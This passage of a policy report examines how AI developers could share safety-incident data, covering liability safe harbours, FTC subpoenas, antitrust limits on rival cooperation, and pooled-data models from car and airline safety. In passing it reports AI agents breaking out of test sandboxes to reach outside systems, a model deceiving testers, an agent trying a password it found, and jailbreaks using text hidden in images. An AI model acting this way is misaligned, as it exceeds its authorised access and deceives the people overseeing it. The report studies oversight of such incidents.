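| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026 |

At the start of December 2026, the Act was due to expire within days. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House's version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, while the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on government contacts with social media companies about speech. The dispute therefore has little to do with whether the protections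 work. Thirty-five business groups have urged Congress to renew the Act, arguing that attackers can use AI to exploit a weakness so soon after its discovery that defenders need to be able to warn one another without legal doubts.

If legal protection matters, sharing should have fallen during the lapses. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. He also saw fewer alerts from the agency CISA, which he attributed to staff and funding cuts.

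That is one informed impression from someone whose members already had contracts, habits and trusted contacts. The lapses were also a weak test because the first lasted only six weeks and the second a few days. The February law was retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), and companies could have guessed that Congress might do this. A company that expects its protection to come back has less reason to stop sharing. No public count of what companies shared with one another before, during and after the lapses has settled whether the lapses reduced sharing.

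Better figures exist for the years when the Act was fully in force, and they suggest that legal protection may not be enough to keep participants sharing. Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's own channel under the Act, passes technical warnings between computers. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The protections had not changed, so the decline had another cause. The inspector general blamed inadequate recruitment for part of the problem.

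The volume of data is an even poorer guide. Participants shared about 12 million indicators and defensive measures in 2020, 810,000 in 2022 and more than 10 million in 2024. The total fell in 2022 largely because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million, left. Most of the recovery came from one cybersecurity company, which contributed 89% of the material in the collection open to all participants. The number of reports an AI exchange receives could be misleading in the same way.

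The Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) argues that Congress should let the Act expire. It claims that the government's channel sends out too much raw data with too little context, and that information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) and commercial services do the job better. This is a reasonable case against the channel but a weaker one against the legal protections, which also cover companies that share directly with each other. The IT-ISAC, one of the centres the critics prefer, credits the Act with helping exchanges to grow, though it benefits from the law and is hardly neutral. But it is surely right to say that the test should be whether the information reduces members' risk, whatever the number of indicators.

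The Act covers only part of what an exchange between AI companies would need. A stolen password or an attacker's jailbreak fits its categories fairly well, but a developer's account of how its own model deceived a tester may not, since the Act does not mention AI. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update, for example to include attempts to copy a model through its outputs. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a draft federal AI bill from June 2026 would have extended the Act through fiscal 2035 and required large developers to report critical safety incidents.

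### Subpoenas for safety-incident records

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC was looking for possible violations of that law, which include unfair practices and misleading claims. It can use such subpoenas to gather evidence before a lawsuit.

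Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

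OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of their failures, and the FTC then subpoenaed the files behind them. A lawyer might therefore advise another developer to disclose less, but the sequence doesn't prove that candour led to the subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency had begun its investigation in the summer. The incidents were serious, and the FTC might have asked for the records even if the companies had said much less. Silence would also have carried a risk, because a company that advertises its safety while hiding known failures may be misleading its customers.

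Still, the subpoenas show the risk a company takes when it writes a frank report. A week before they went out, Brinsa (2026) argued in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that safety documents and incident logs were starting to look like evidence. The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. It has not named them, and nothing public indicates that they include an information exchange. But an exchange that holds rivals' confidential reports without a statutory privilege would have to consider how to respond to such a demand, because a promise of confidentiality between members does not bind a regulator with a subpoena.

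Protections like those in other fields would not have blocked most of this request. Hospitals still have to produce original records, and the FAA can still use radar data. A similar rule for AI would protect an analysis that OpenAI wrote for an exchange, but the FTC could still demand the agents' logs, internal messages about the outage and the company's advertising.

The events of 2026 also count against the claim that companies stay silent without protection. Anthropic had no safe harbour when it disclosed its models' break-ins in July. According to Brinsa, the two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could perhaps have kept quiet for a long time. But it had other reasons to speak, including OpenAI's earlier announcement and the risk that an employee or the testing partner would reveal the break-ins later. A smaller company under less scrutiny might have decided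 differently. It is also easier to publish the facts of a break-in than to tell rivals which manager overruled which warning, though rivals may need that information most.

### Whether protection shelters negligence

Critics of safe harbours worry that if a company can keep its most revealing documents out of court, people harmed by its AI systems may be unable to prove that it was careless. Companies would then have less reason to take care.

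Reducing liability for companies that report failures could also weaken their incentive to prevent them. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 4 and prevents a failure with an expected liability of 6. The developer would take the precaution. If reporting the failure afterwards would cut the liability to 3, the precaution would cost more than it saves, and the developer may skip it and plan to file a report. The law would then get candid reports of failures that developers would otherwise have prevented.

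Most existing schemes limit this effect by protecting what a contributor says about an event while keeping it liable for the event itself. In the example, the developer would still face the liability of 6 and would still buy the precaution. The separation is never perfect, because some cases depend on what a company thought at the time, and its later analysis may be the clearest evidence of that. Some victims will therefore lose cases they might have won. Supporters have to argue that the shared lessons prevent more harm than this causes, which is more plausible for frequent, preventable failures than for rare ones.

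NASA's system goes further and waives the penalty, so it needs stricter conditions. The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which is for companies, may be the better model for AI. An airline can avoid a fine for a violation if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency learns of it independently. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not call the airline's fitness to operate into question. The airline must also stop the violation immediately and make a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA.

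In the Hugging Face case, rules like these would have given OpenAI a strong reason to report early and much less protection if it waited. In late May, when its agents first reached the internet, OpenAI could have reported a breached safeguard with no known victim. By 20 July, the victim had called the FBI, and OpenAI's staff had twice let testing continue after a warning sign. A court might need to decide whether those decisions were honest mistakes or negligence, and a waiver should not settle that question in advance.

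An AI safe harbour would need some conditions of its own. A company should have to preserve the agents' logs and warn anyone affected before it claims protection, because a report to an exchange does not help a victim who is still exposed. The company should lose protection if it conceals a material fact or repeats a failure it had promised to fix. Reporting deadlines should run from when the company should reasonably have noticed the event, whereas the ten-day limit for pilots can run from when the pilot actually noticed it.

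Even a well-drafted scheme should not be used for both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely combine the two, because the threat of a fine discourages the reports that learning depends on. They suggest separate systems. American cybersecurity law already has this structure. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, while the 2015 Act protects voluntary warnings. AI could follow the same pattern, provided that companies can't meet the compulsory duty by sending everything to the protected channel.

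### What would settle the question for AI

The three precedents suggest that protection helps when it gives contributors something they value and can rely on. They don't show how much difference it would make to AI developers, some of whom already disclose a good deal. To find out, researchers would need to estimate how many failures go unreported, which they can't do by counting reports.

A second, independent source can help estimate how many incidents a developer leaves unreported. Suppose a developer reports 40 cases in a year in which its agents reached outside systems without permission. Cloud providers separately record 30 such cases involving the developer, and its reports include 12 of them, or 40%. If the developer also reported 40% of the cases that the providers missed, there were about 100 cases in total. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but serious cases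 are more likely to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher. Auditors could check the result by searching a random sample of the developer's transcripts.

Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the records and extra detail for another 7%. Few pilots feel guilty about hitting an animal, so the figure shows how complete reporting can be when the reporter has almost nothing to lose. Companies would presumably report their own negligence much less completely.

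A government could then introduce a safe harbour for one kind of event, such as an agent's escape from an internal test, and leave similar events unprotected for a year or two. If the estimated share of escapes reported rose from 40% to 70% while the share for other events stayed the same, the protection would explain much of the increase. If companies filed more reports but most described trivial blocked logins, it would mostly have added paperwork. Investigators would also need to compare the reports with the underlying logs to see whether companies had become more willing to admit their own mistakes.

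To test the critics' objection, researchers could count the cases in which a court refused a victim a protected document and no original record could replace it. They could also compare how often protected and unprotected companies repeat a failure. A rise in repeat failures among protected companies would be a strong reason to tighten the conditions or end the scheme.

The October subpoenas will provide a rougher test in the meantime. If developers' disclosures become shorter and vaguer over the next year, supporters of protection will have a better case. But the White House's AI task force complicated that comparison the week before the subpoenas, when it announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and repair immediately when incidents occur. Companies now face a new demand to report just as the risks of reporting have become clearer.

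## Whether rivals can share safety data under competition law

A company that has legal protection for a frank report may still not be allowed to send it to competitors. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, can restrict communication between rivals because companies that know one another's plans can raise prices or hold back products without signing an agreement. Two AI developers can almost certainly warn each other about a flaw in their models, but they probably can't agree between themselves to delay a release, and cases that fall between these two are harder to judge.

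### From a warning to a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are normally illegal *per se*, which means a court doesn't ask whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. Two developers who agreed on a minimum price for their safest models could not defend the agreement by showing that they spent all the extra money on safety research. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm.

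The Justice Department and the FTC enforce competition law, but state attorneys general and private parties can sue too, and a private claimant can win three times its losses. A company therefore can't rely on a friendly administration in Washington to protect it from lawsuits.

Suppose a developer finds that text hidden in an image gets past its model's safeguards. It sends the image to five rivals with a note on how to reproduce the fault, and each rival decides alone what to do. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition, because the notice contains nothing about prices, customers or release plans, and every company that acts on it improves its product.

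Suppose two developers tell each other the launch dates of their next models so that their security teams can prepare for a wave of attacks. The purpose is sensible, but a developer that knows its rival won't launch until June can delay its own launch or keep its prices up until then. An American court would probably judge the exchange by its effects. But a claimant could use it as evidence of a secret agreement to take turns launching, which might be illegal whatever its effects. The security teams could get most of the benefit by describing the attacks they expect and leaving out the launch dates.

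A joint pause carries the most legal risk. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products is, in form, a limit on output.

Much depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. Felstead applies the law to four versions of it:

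- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Nobody has agreed to anything, so the risk is small.
- The developers sign a contract to pause. A court could well treat this as illegal in itself.
- Each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
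- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the problem disappears.

A pause is likely to hold only if the companies commit to it, check on one another and penalise cheating. These measures would also help a claimant prove that an agreement existed.

Safety is not a reliable defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside any transaction, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

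The engineers lost their argument that safety matters more than competition, but the vulnerability notice doesn't depend on that argument. The notice is lawful because it makes products better, which is what competition is supposed to do. An exchange limited to technical facts can avoid the engineers' argument in the same way.

### What American officials have told companies

In 2014 some companies were withholding information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned that sharing it with competitors might break antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC responded with a joint statement that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, enough doubt remained that Congress put an antitrust exemption into the 2015 cybersecurity law.

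Companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the two agencies issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew them on 11 December 2024, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's (2026) comments to an official inquiry into new ones. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal and has said it "left millions of businesses in the dark". Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has called a replacement "key to promoting certainty", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In the same inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked the agencies to apply the rule of reason to AI collaboration by default and to add safe harbours where appropriate.

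No replacement had become public by early December 2026. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on 17 November, shows antitrust experts still debating whether companies needed one. The business group asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would help. One expert thought companies deserved "prompt (!)" replies when they ask the agencies about a specific plan.

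A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on whether the agency would object to a proposed arrangement. The answer often takes months. That is too slow for two researchers who want to compare notes on a jailbreak the same day, but it would suit a standing exchange whose rules stay the same from one report to the next. Companies can also notify the government of a formal joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits the damages they might have to pay. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests, which is probably right for a standing exchange.

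Unlike legislation, a federal agency's guidance doesn't stop private claimants or states from suing. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can authorise safety coordination despite federal antitrust law. Supreme Court decisions allow a state to displace competition in this way only if it adopts a clear policy and actively supervises the companies. A state would therefore need a statute and staff with the expertise to supervise them.

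### How Europe treats the same exchanges

The EU bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by their object or by their effect. A restriction by object resembles an American *per se* offence, except that a company can in principle still seek an exemption. To qualify, it must show that the arrangement brings benefits, shares them with consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

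Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, rivals who reveal their future prices or output plans to each other may commit a restriction by object, which the Commission can establish without proving harmful effects. A single meeting can be enough. For most other information, the Commission assesses the likely effects by considering how commercially sensitive, recent and detailed the information is and how few companies are in the market. Sharing a vulnerability notice should be acceptable. Sharing launch dates is riskier in the EU than in the United States, especially among a handful of leading developers.

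In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, during technical talks, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The Commission accepted some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as work on common quality standards. AI developers could likewise share a test for jailbreaks, but they couldn't agree without legal risk not to build stronger safeguards than the law requires.

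European law is more favorable to joint research. According to a 2023 regulation quoted by Felstead, joint research agreements are most likely to promote progress when the partners bring complementary skills or assets. But an American exemption would not protect a company from the European Commission.

### Distillation and the limits of caution

Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs. It has legitimate uses, but American developers complain of "adversarial" distillation, in which a competitor uses false accounts to copy a model on a large scale, against the developer's terms. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that Chinese labs used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. Such copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial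 one because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards.

If someone copying AI models spreads their requests across several developers, no single developer can see all of the activity. The developers could compare suspicious accounts, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and prompts, scrambling the prompts so that they can find matches without revealing the text.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Assefi would not comment on the arrangement but said the Justice Department monitored this kind of thing. In June, however, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told Congress that because of antitrust concerns, members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation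 and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security.

Both accounts can be true. Companies can share signs of copying, much as they would share a vulnerability notice, and each close the user accounts it finds. But discussing countermeasures soon leads to questions such as which customers they should all refuse or what limits they should all put on use, and an agreement on those points could look like a boycott or a restriction on output. Meserole was also speaking about the Forum's six members, and three of them may have gone further on their own. The testimony doesn't support Just Security's broader claim that American companies are not working together at all to stop distillation.

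The legal risk grows quickly if developers go from exchanging technical warnings to jointly delaying releases. A developer can slow copying by releasing a new model only to trusted partners at first. But if a rival releases a comparable model to everyone, the copier uses that one instead, so the developers would have to restrict their releases together.

### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides leading the effort in the House. It would create an antitrust exemption for work on six risks:

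- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation one of them controls, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down.
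- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and help one another with software, data or staff. They would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Under the bill's definition, any other purpose could play no more than an insubstantial part. A company that received information would also need reasonable internal controls on using it for other purposes.

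The exemption would also cover agreements to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. According to Schiff's summary, companies must give advance notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits, so an engineer could send a vulnerability report without the department being notified first.

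If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had met the conditions on good faith and purpose. If they failed, the attorney general could seek an injunction. Even if they proved they had met those conditions, a court could stop them if the attorney general showed that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. A joint pause might do this, for example, by letting a reckless developer take the lead.

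The bill would do little for everyday safety data. It would cover a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, and very likely an agent's escape from a sandbox. It would not normally cover a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose, a hiring tool that discriminates, or a model that helps a fraudster write emails. Sharing data about such failures is probably lawful already, for the same reason that the vulnerability notice is. But the bill has no clause confirming this, and a cautious lawyer might read the six risks as the limits of what is safe to discuss. It would help to add a sentence stating that the exemption implies nothing about whether other exchanges are lawful.

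As far as public reporting shows, the AI antitrust exemption had not become law by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill, but no later report shows that it survived negotiations.

### Could common rules shut out smaller developers?

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) quotes support for the bill from Google, the health sector's sharing centre and several AI safety groups. It also quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who considers the exemption "well crafted" to minimise the risk to competition.

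The politics became harder in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for leading developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. AI companies then sought a broader exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

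Critics can point to a motive for Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development would help it keep its lead.

Established companies have used safety rules against newcomers before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with more than 200 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. They won by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust liability.

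Suppose the leading AI developers agreed that a powerful model is safe only if its maker can monitor every use and withdraw the model after an incident. No developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could comply. The rule would have a real safety justification, because safeguards outside the model don't carry over when someone downloads it. It would therefore be hard to tell whether the rule was meant to improve safety or exclude rivals. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could also be suspected of trying to exclude rivals.

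The bill's safeguards deal with this danger unevenly.

| Safeguard | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive purpose, with the burden of proof on the companies | A substantial commercial purpose defeats the exemption | One rule can improve safety and protect a lead, and internal documents may not show which mattered |
| Ban on price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts | Keeps these outside the protection for sharing | The ban does not mention coordinated delays |
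| Written notice of a delay | Officials learn of it before it starts | They need not approve it, and the public, including any excluded rival, can't see the notice |
| Injunctions | A court can stop the conduct | Once the companies prove their purpose, the attorney general has to show greater safety risk, and harm to a rival is not enough |
| Private lawsuits | A rival can still sue over conduct outside the exemption | The rival has to find out about the agreement first |

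The clause on delays isn't limited to the companies' own models. For example, three developers and two cloud providers could agree not to host a rival's open-weight model until it passed a test the developers had written. They would have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, which might be difficult, but the bill's ban on boycotts would not clearly apply.

The safeguards look adequate for sharing information but are too weak for joint delays. Congress could pass the information-sharing provisions alone. If it also wanted to allow joint delays, it could extend the boycott ban to cover them, let companies delay only their own models, set a time limit, and require each notice to be published once the danger had passed.

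### Law or rivalry

People who want the law changed say it is holding companies back. Just Security's article calls antitrust fear "a central factor", and reports that employees of leading developers often say the same in private. Its authors helped develop the proposal behind the bill, so they have a stake in that claim. Companies may also find it easier to blame their lawyers than to admit they don't want to help a competitor. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

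Ferguson described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and pointed to nearly weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Yet the Forum's members set up their exchange, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, without any new antitrust exemption. The 2025 tests began about six months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines. Antitrust law also doesn't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out of the alliance behind SAFE, whose draft concerns technical incident reports.

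Rivalry and the fear of lawsuits by injured parties are probably greater barriers to sharing warnings about flaws than antitrust law is. But antitrust law is a serious barrier to joint countermeasures and pauses. Distillation is the best evidence of this, because all the leading developers lose when someone copies their models this way. If they still hesitate to discuss a common defence, rivalry is a less convincing explanation.

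Without waiting for Congress, the Forum could test whether antitrust law is the main obstacle to sharing. It could submit its sharing rules to the Justice Department for a business review letter, and ask members to record the reason whenever they delay or withhold a warning, whether antitrust, another legal risk, or commercial harm. If the department approved the rules and members then shared much more, antitrust law was the main obstacle. If they still shared little, the obstacle was rivalry or one of the other legal risks they had recorded.

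## Who controls pooled data and what it may be used for

Even when competition law lets rivals share a report, they have to settle who controls it after the contributor hands it over. Several parties can have a legitimate claim on the same file without any of them owning it outright, so ownership is a poor guide, though companies often treat control as a question of ownership.

### Several claims on one log

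In the hypothetical insurance case, an AI agent tried to log in to a repair network with a password it had found. The session log would contain the agent's written reasoning, which the model's developer may regard as a trade secret. It would also contain the insurer's rules for settling claims, a driver's name and accident details, and the repair network's password. The insurer holds the log, but the developer, the driver and the repair network could all object if the insurer sent it to an exchange.

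If the insurer cut everything anyone objected to, investigators would have little left to study. They would lose the agent's reasoning, for example, which may be the only record of why it tried the password.

Three kinds of rules mostly determine what each party may do with pooled data. Contracts bind the companies that sign them. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives rights to the people the data describes, whoever holds it.

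| Right | What mainly sets it | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a report | Contracts with suppliers and customers; privacy law for personal data | A confidentiality clause can stop a deployer from sending a log |
| See a report | The exchange's membership contract | A trade secret can lose protection if people with no duty of confidence see it |
| Analyse it | The same contract; privacy law limits new uses of personal data | Staff can't forget what they have read |
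| Publish findings | The contract, often through a vote or review | A finding can expose a company or a person without naming them |
| Withdraw data | The contract; European privacy law sometimes lets people have their personal data erased | Nobody can recall a published result or a lesson already learned |
| Refuse disclosure to a court or regulator | Statute and court rules | A contract can oblige the exchange to object, but can't defeat a valid subpoena |

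Contracts that companies signed before joining an exchange may cause the most trouble. The Linux Foundation says SAFE, the proposed exchange for deployers, would respect existing contractual obligations. So an insurer whose supply contract forbids it to disclose how a model behaves might need the developer's permission to report that the model failed. Members could avoid this by agreeing, when they join, that such clauses don't apply to reports sent to the exchange, but a developer outside the exchange could still refuse permission.

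### How rival carmakers pool their data

Competing carmakers have had a working arrangement for controlling and using pooled safety data since 2018. Eleven of them, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, belong to the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which studies driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. The other main member is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, receives and analyses the data.

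The members have signed a binding charter and agreements that list the permitted uses of the data, according to Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, every decision of the governing board needs the agreement of all participants, and the regulator has one vote, like each carmaker. Members choose the studies together and may leave at any time. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, pays the whole cost.

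The members do not see one another's data. PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) sets out who receives what:

- MITRE sees what each carmaker submits.
- Every member receives the combined results, as figures, dashboards and datasets.
- Each carmaker also receives a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average.
- The government receives only combined results, and never a carmaker's data or its private comparison.

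MITRE also needs data from at least three carmakers before it produces a result. If only two contributed, each could subtract its own figures from the total to work out its rival's, but with three, each can work out only the sum of the other two. Because of this rule, the analysts had to leave some models out of their first study.

Member carmakers do not have to contribute data to every study. Nissan supplied data for the first study but not the second, while still a member. A right to leave has little effect once a study is published, because nobody can remove one company's data from a published average.

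### What the carmakers learned

PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) used data from nine carmakers on 98 million vehicles of 168 models. MITRE matched the vehicles by identification number to police records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It identified 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed, including 2.1 million in types of crash relevant to the features studied.

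The analysts did not have reliable mileage figures for each car, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. They compared two kinds of crash instead. A car's automatic braking should stop it from hitting the vehicle in front, but should make little difference to how often someone else hits it from behind. The number of times cars were hit from behind therefore gives a rough measure of how much they were driven.

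Suppose cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 50 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, while cars without it hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. The first ratio is half the second, so automatic braking appears to halve these crashes. The real analysis also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

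The real figure was close to that, with 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes for cars with automatic emergency braking. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023, which suggests that carmakers had improved the technology. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) put the reduction at 55.3% for crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries.

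The results on braking for pedestrians and cyclists best show why carmakers might pool their data. The first study covered 47 million vehicles and detected no effect. The second covered about twice as many and found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. An effect that small is hard for one company to find in its own records.

The partnership has since looked for circumstances in which automatic braking may work less well. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that cars with the feature made up an unexpectedly large share of front-to-rear crashes involving older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. The researchers see reason to investigate further but have not proven that the braking is less effective in those circumstances. They could not tell in any of the studies whether a driver had switched the feature off.

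The published results also don't show which carmaker's brakes work worst, so buyers can't use them to choose between two cars, though each carmaker can compare its own cars with the average. Carmakers might not have joined on other terms. But if an AI exchange had the same rule, a hospital couldn't find out which developer's model most often fails to follow its instructions.

Two parts of the method would be useful for AI. A shared identification number let MITRE match a carmaker's records to police records without either party having to recognise the other's. AI companies would need something similar to link a deployer's report to the exact version of a developer's model. They could also copy the comparison between crashes. To judge a safeguard against the use of stolen passwords, an exchange could compare attempts to use them with ordinary failures that the safeguard should not affect,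 such as timeouts. The exchange would then not need to count everything agents had done.

### How airlines control studies of their flights

NHTSA and the carmakers modelled their partnership on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that the FAA and the aviation industry started in 2007. ASIAS is separate from the reporting system that NASA runs for pilots. It combines data that aircraft record automatically with radar tracks and voluntary reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The FAA (2020) told Congress that 45 airlines had signed data-sharing agreements and that ASIAS had access to more than 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports.

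The agreements allow the data to be used only to find, monitor and reduce safety problems that affect the system as a whole. Nobody may use it to punish an airline or a crew. MITRE holds the data here too, and removes details such as an aircraft's tail number before combining the different records of a flight. According to the FAA, participants would not share sensitive data until these protections were in place.

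An executive board approves each study. ASIAS lists the board's members as aircraft operators, labour groups, manufacturers and government agencies. A team from the participating organisations examines a possible problem and explains its significance to the board, which can then authorise a deeper study or pass the information to other safety groups. An airline's data may therefore go into a study that the airline did not request, but the board must first agree to the study's purpose.

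The board's power is clearest when an outsider wants the data. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, signed an agreement with ASIAS in November 2012. Rosenkrans (2013), in *Sharing the Wealth*, describes how a request works:

1. The NTSB decides whether to ask, then checks informally with the leaders of the ASIAS analysis team that they have something useful.
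2. It makes a formal request, and investigators and analysts form a working group that meets at MITRE.
3. The group may follow leads that fall within the request. It needs the executive board's permission to go further.
4. Nothing leaves the group until both sides agree that it should. The board then decides whether the NTSB may publish it.

If an airliner ran off a runway because its crew were slow to raise the panels that help it brake, the NTSB could not use ASIAS data to compare the crew with the industry norm. If an aircraft landed short because of ice in its fuel system, the ASIAS board would probably allow a comparison with other airlines' experience, because that would describe how a system works rather than judge a crew. When the board refuses, investigators may still know where to look next, but they have to leave the ASIAS material out of their report.

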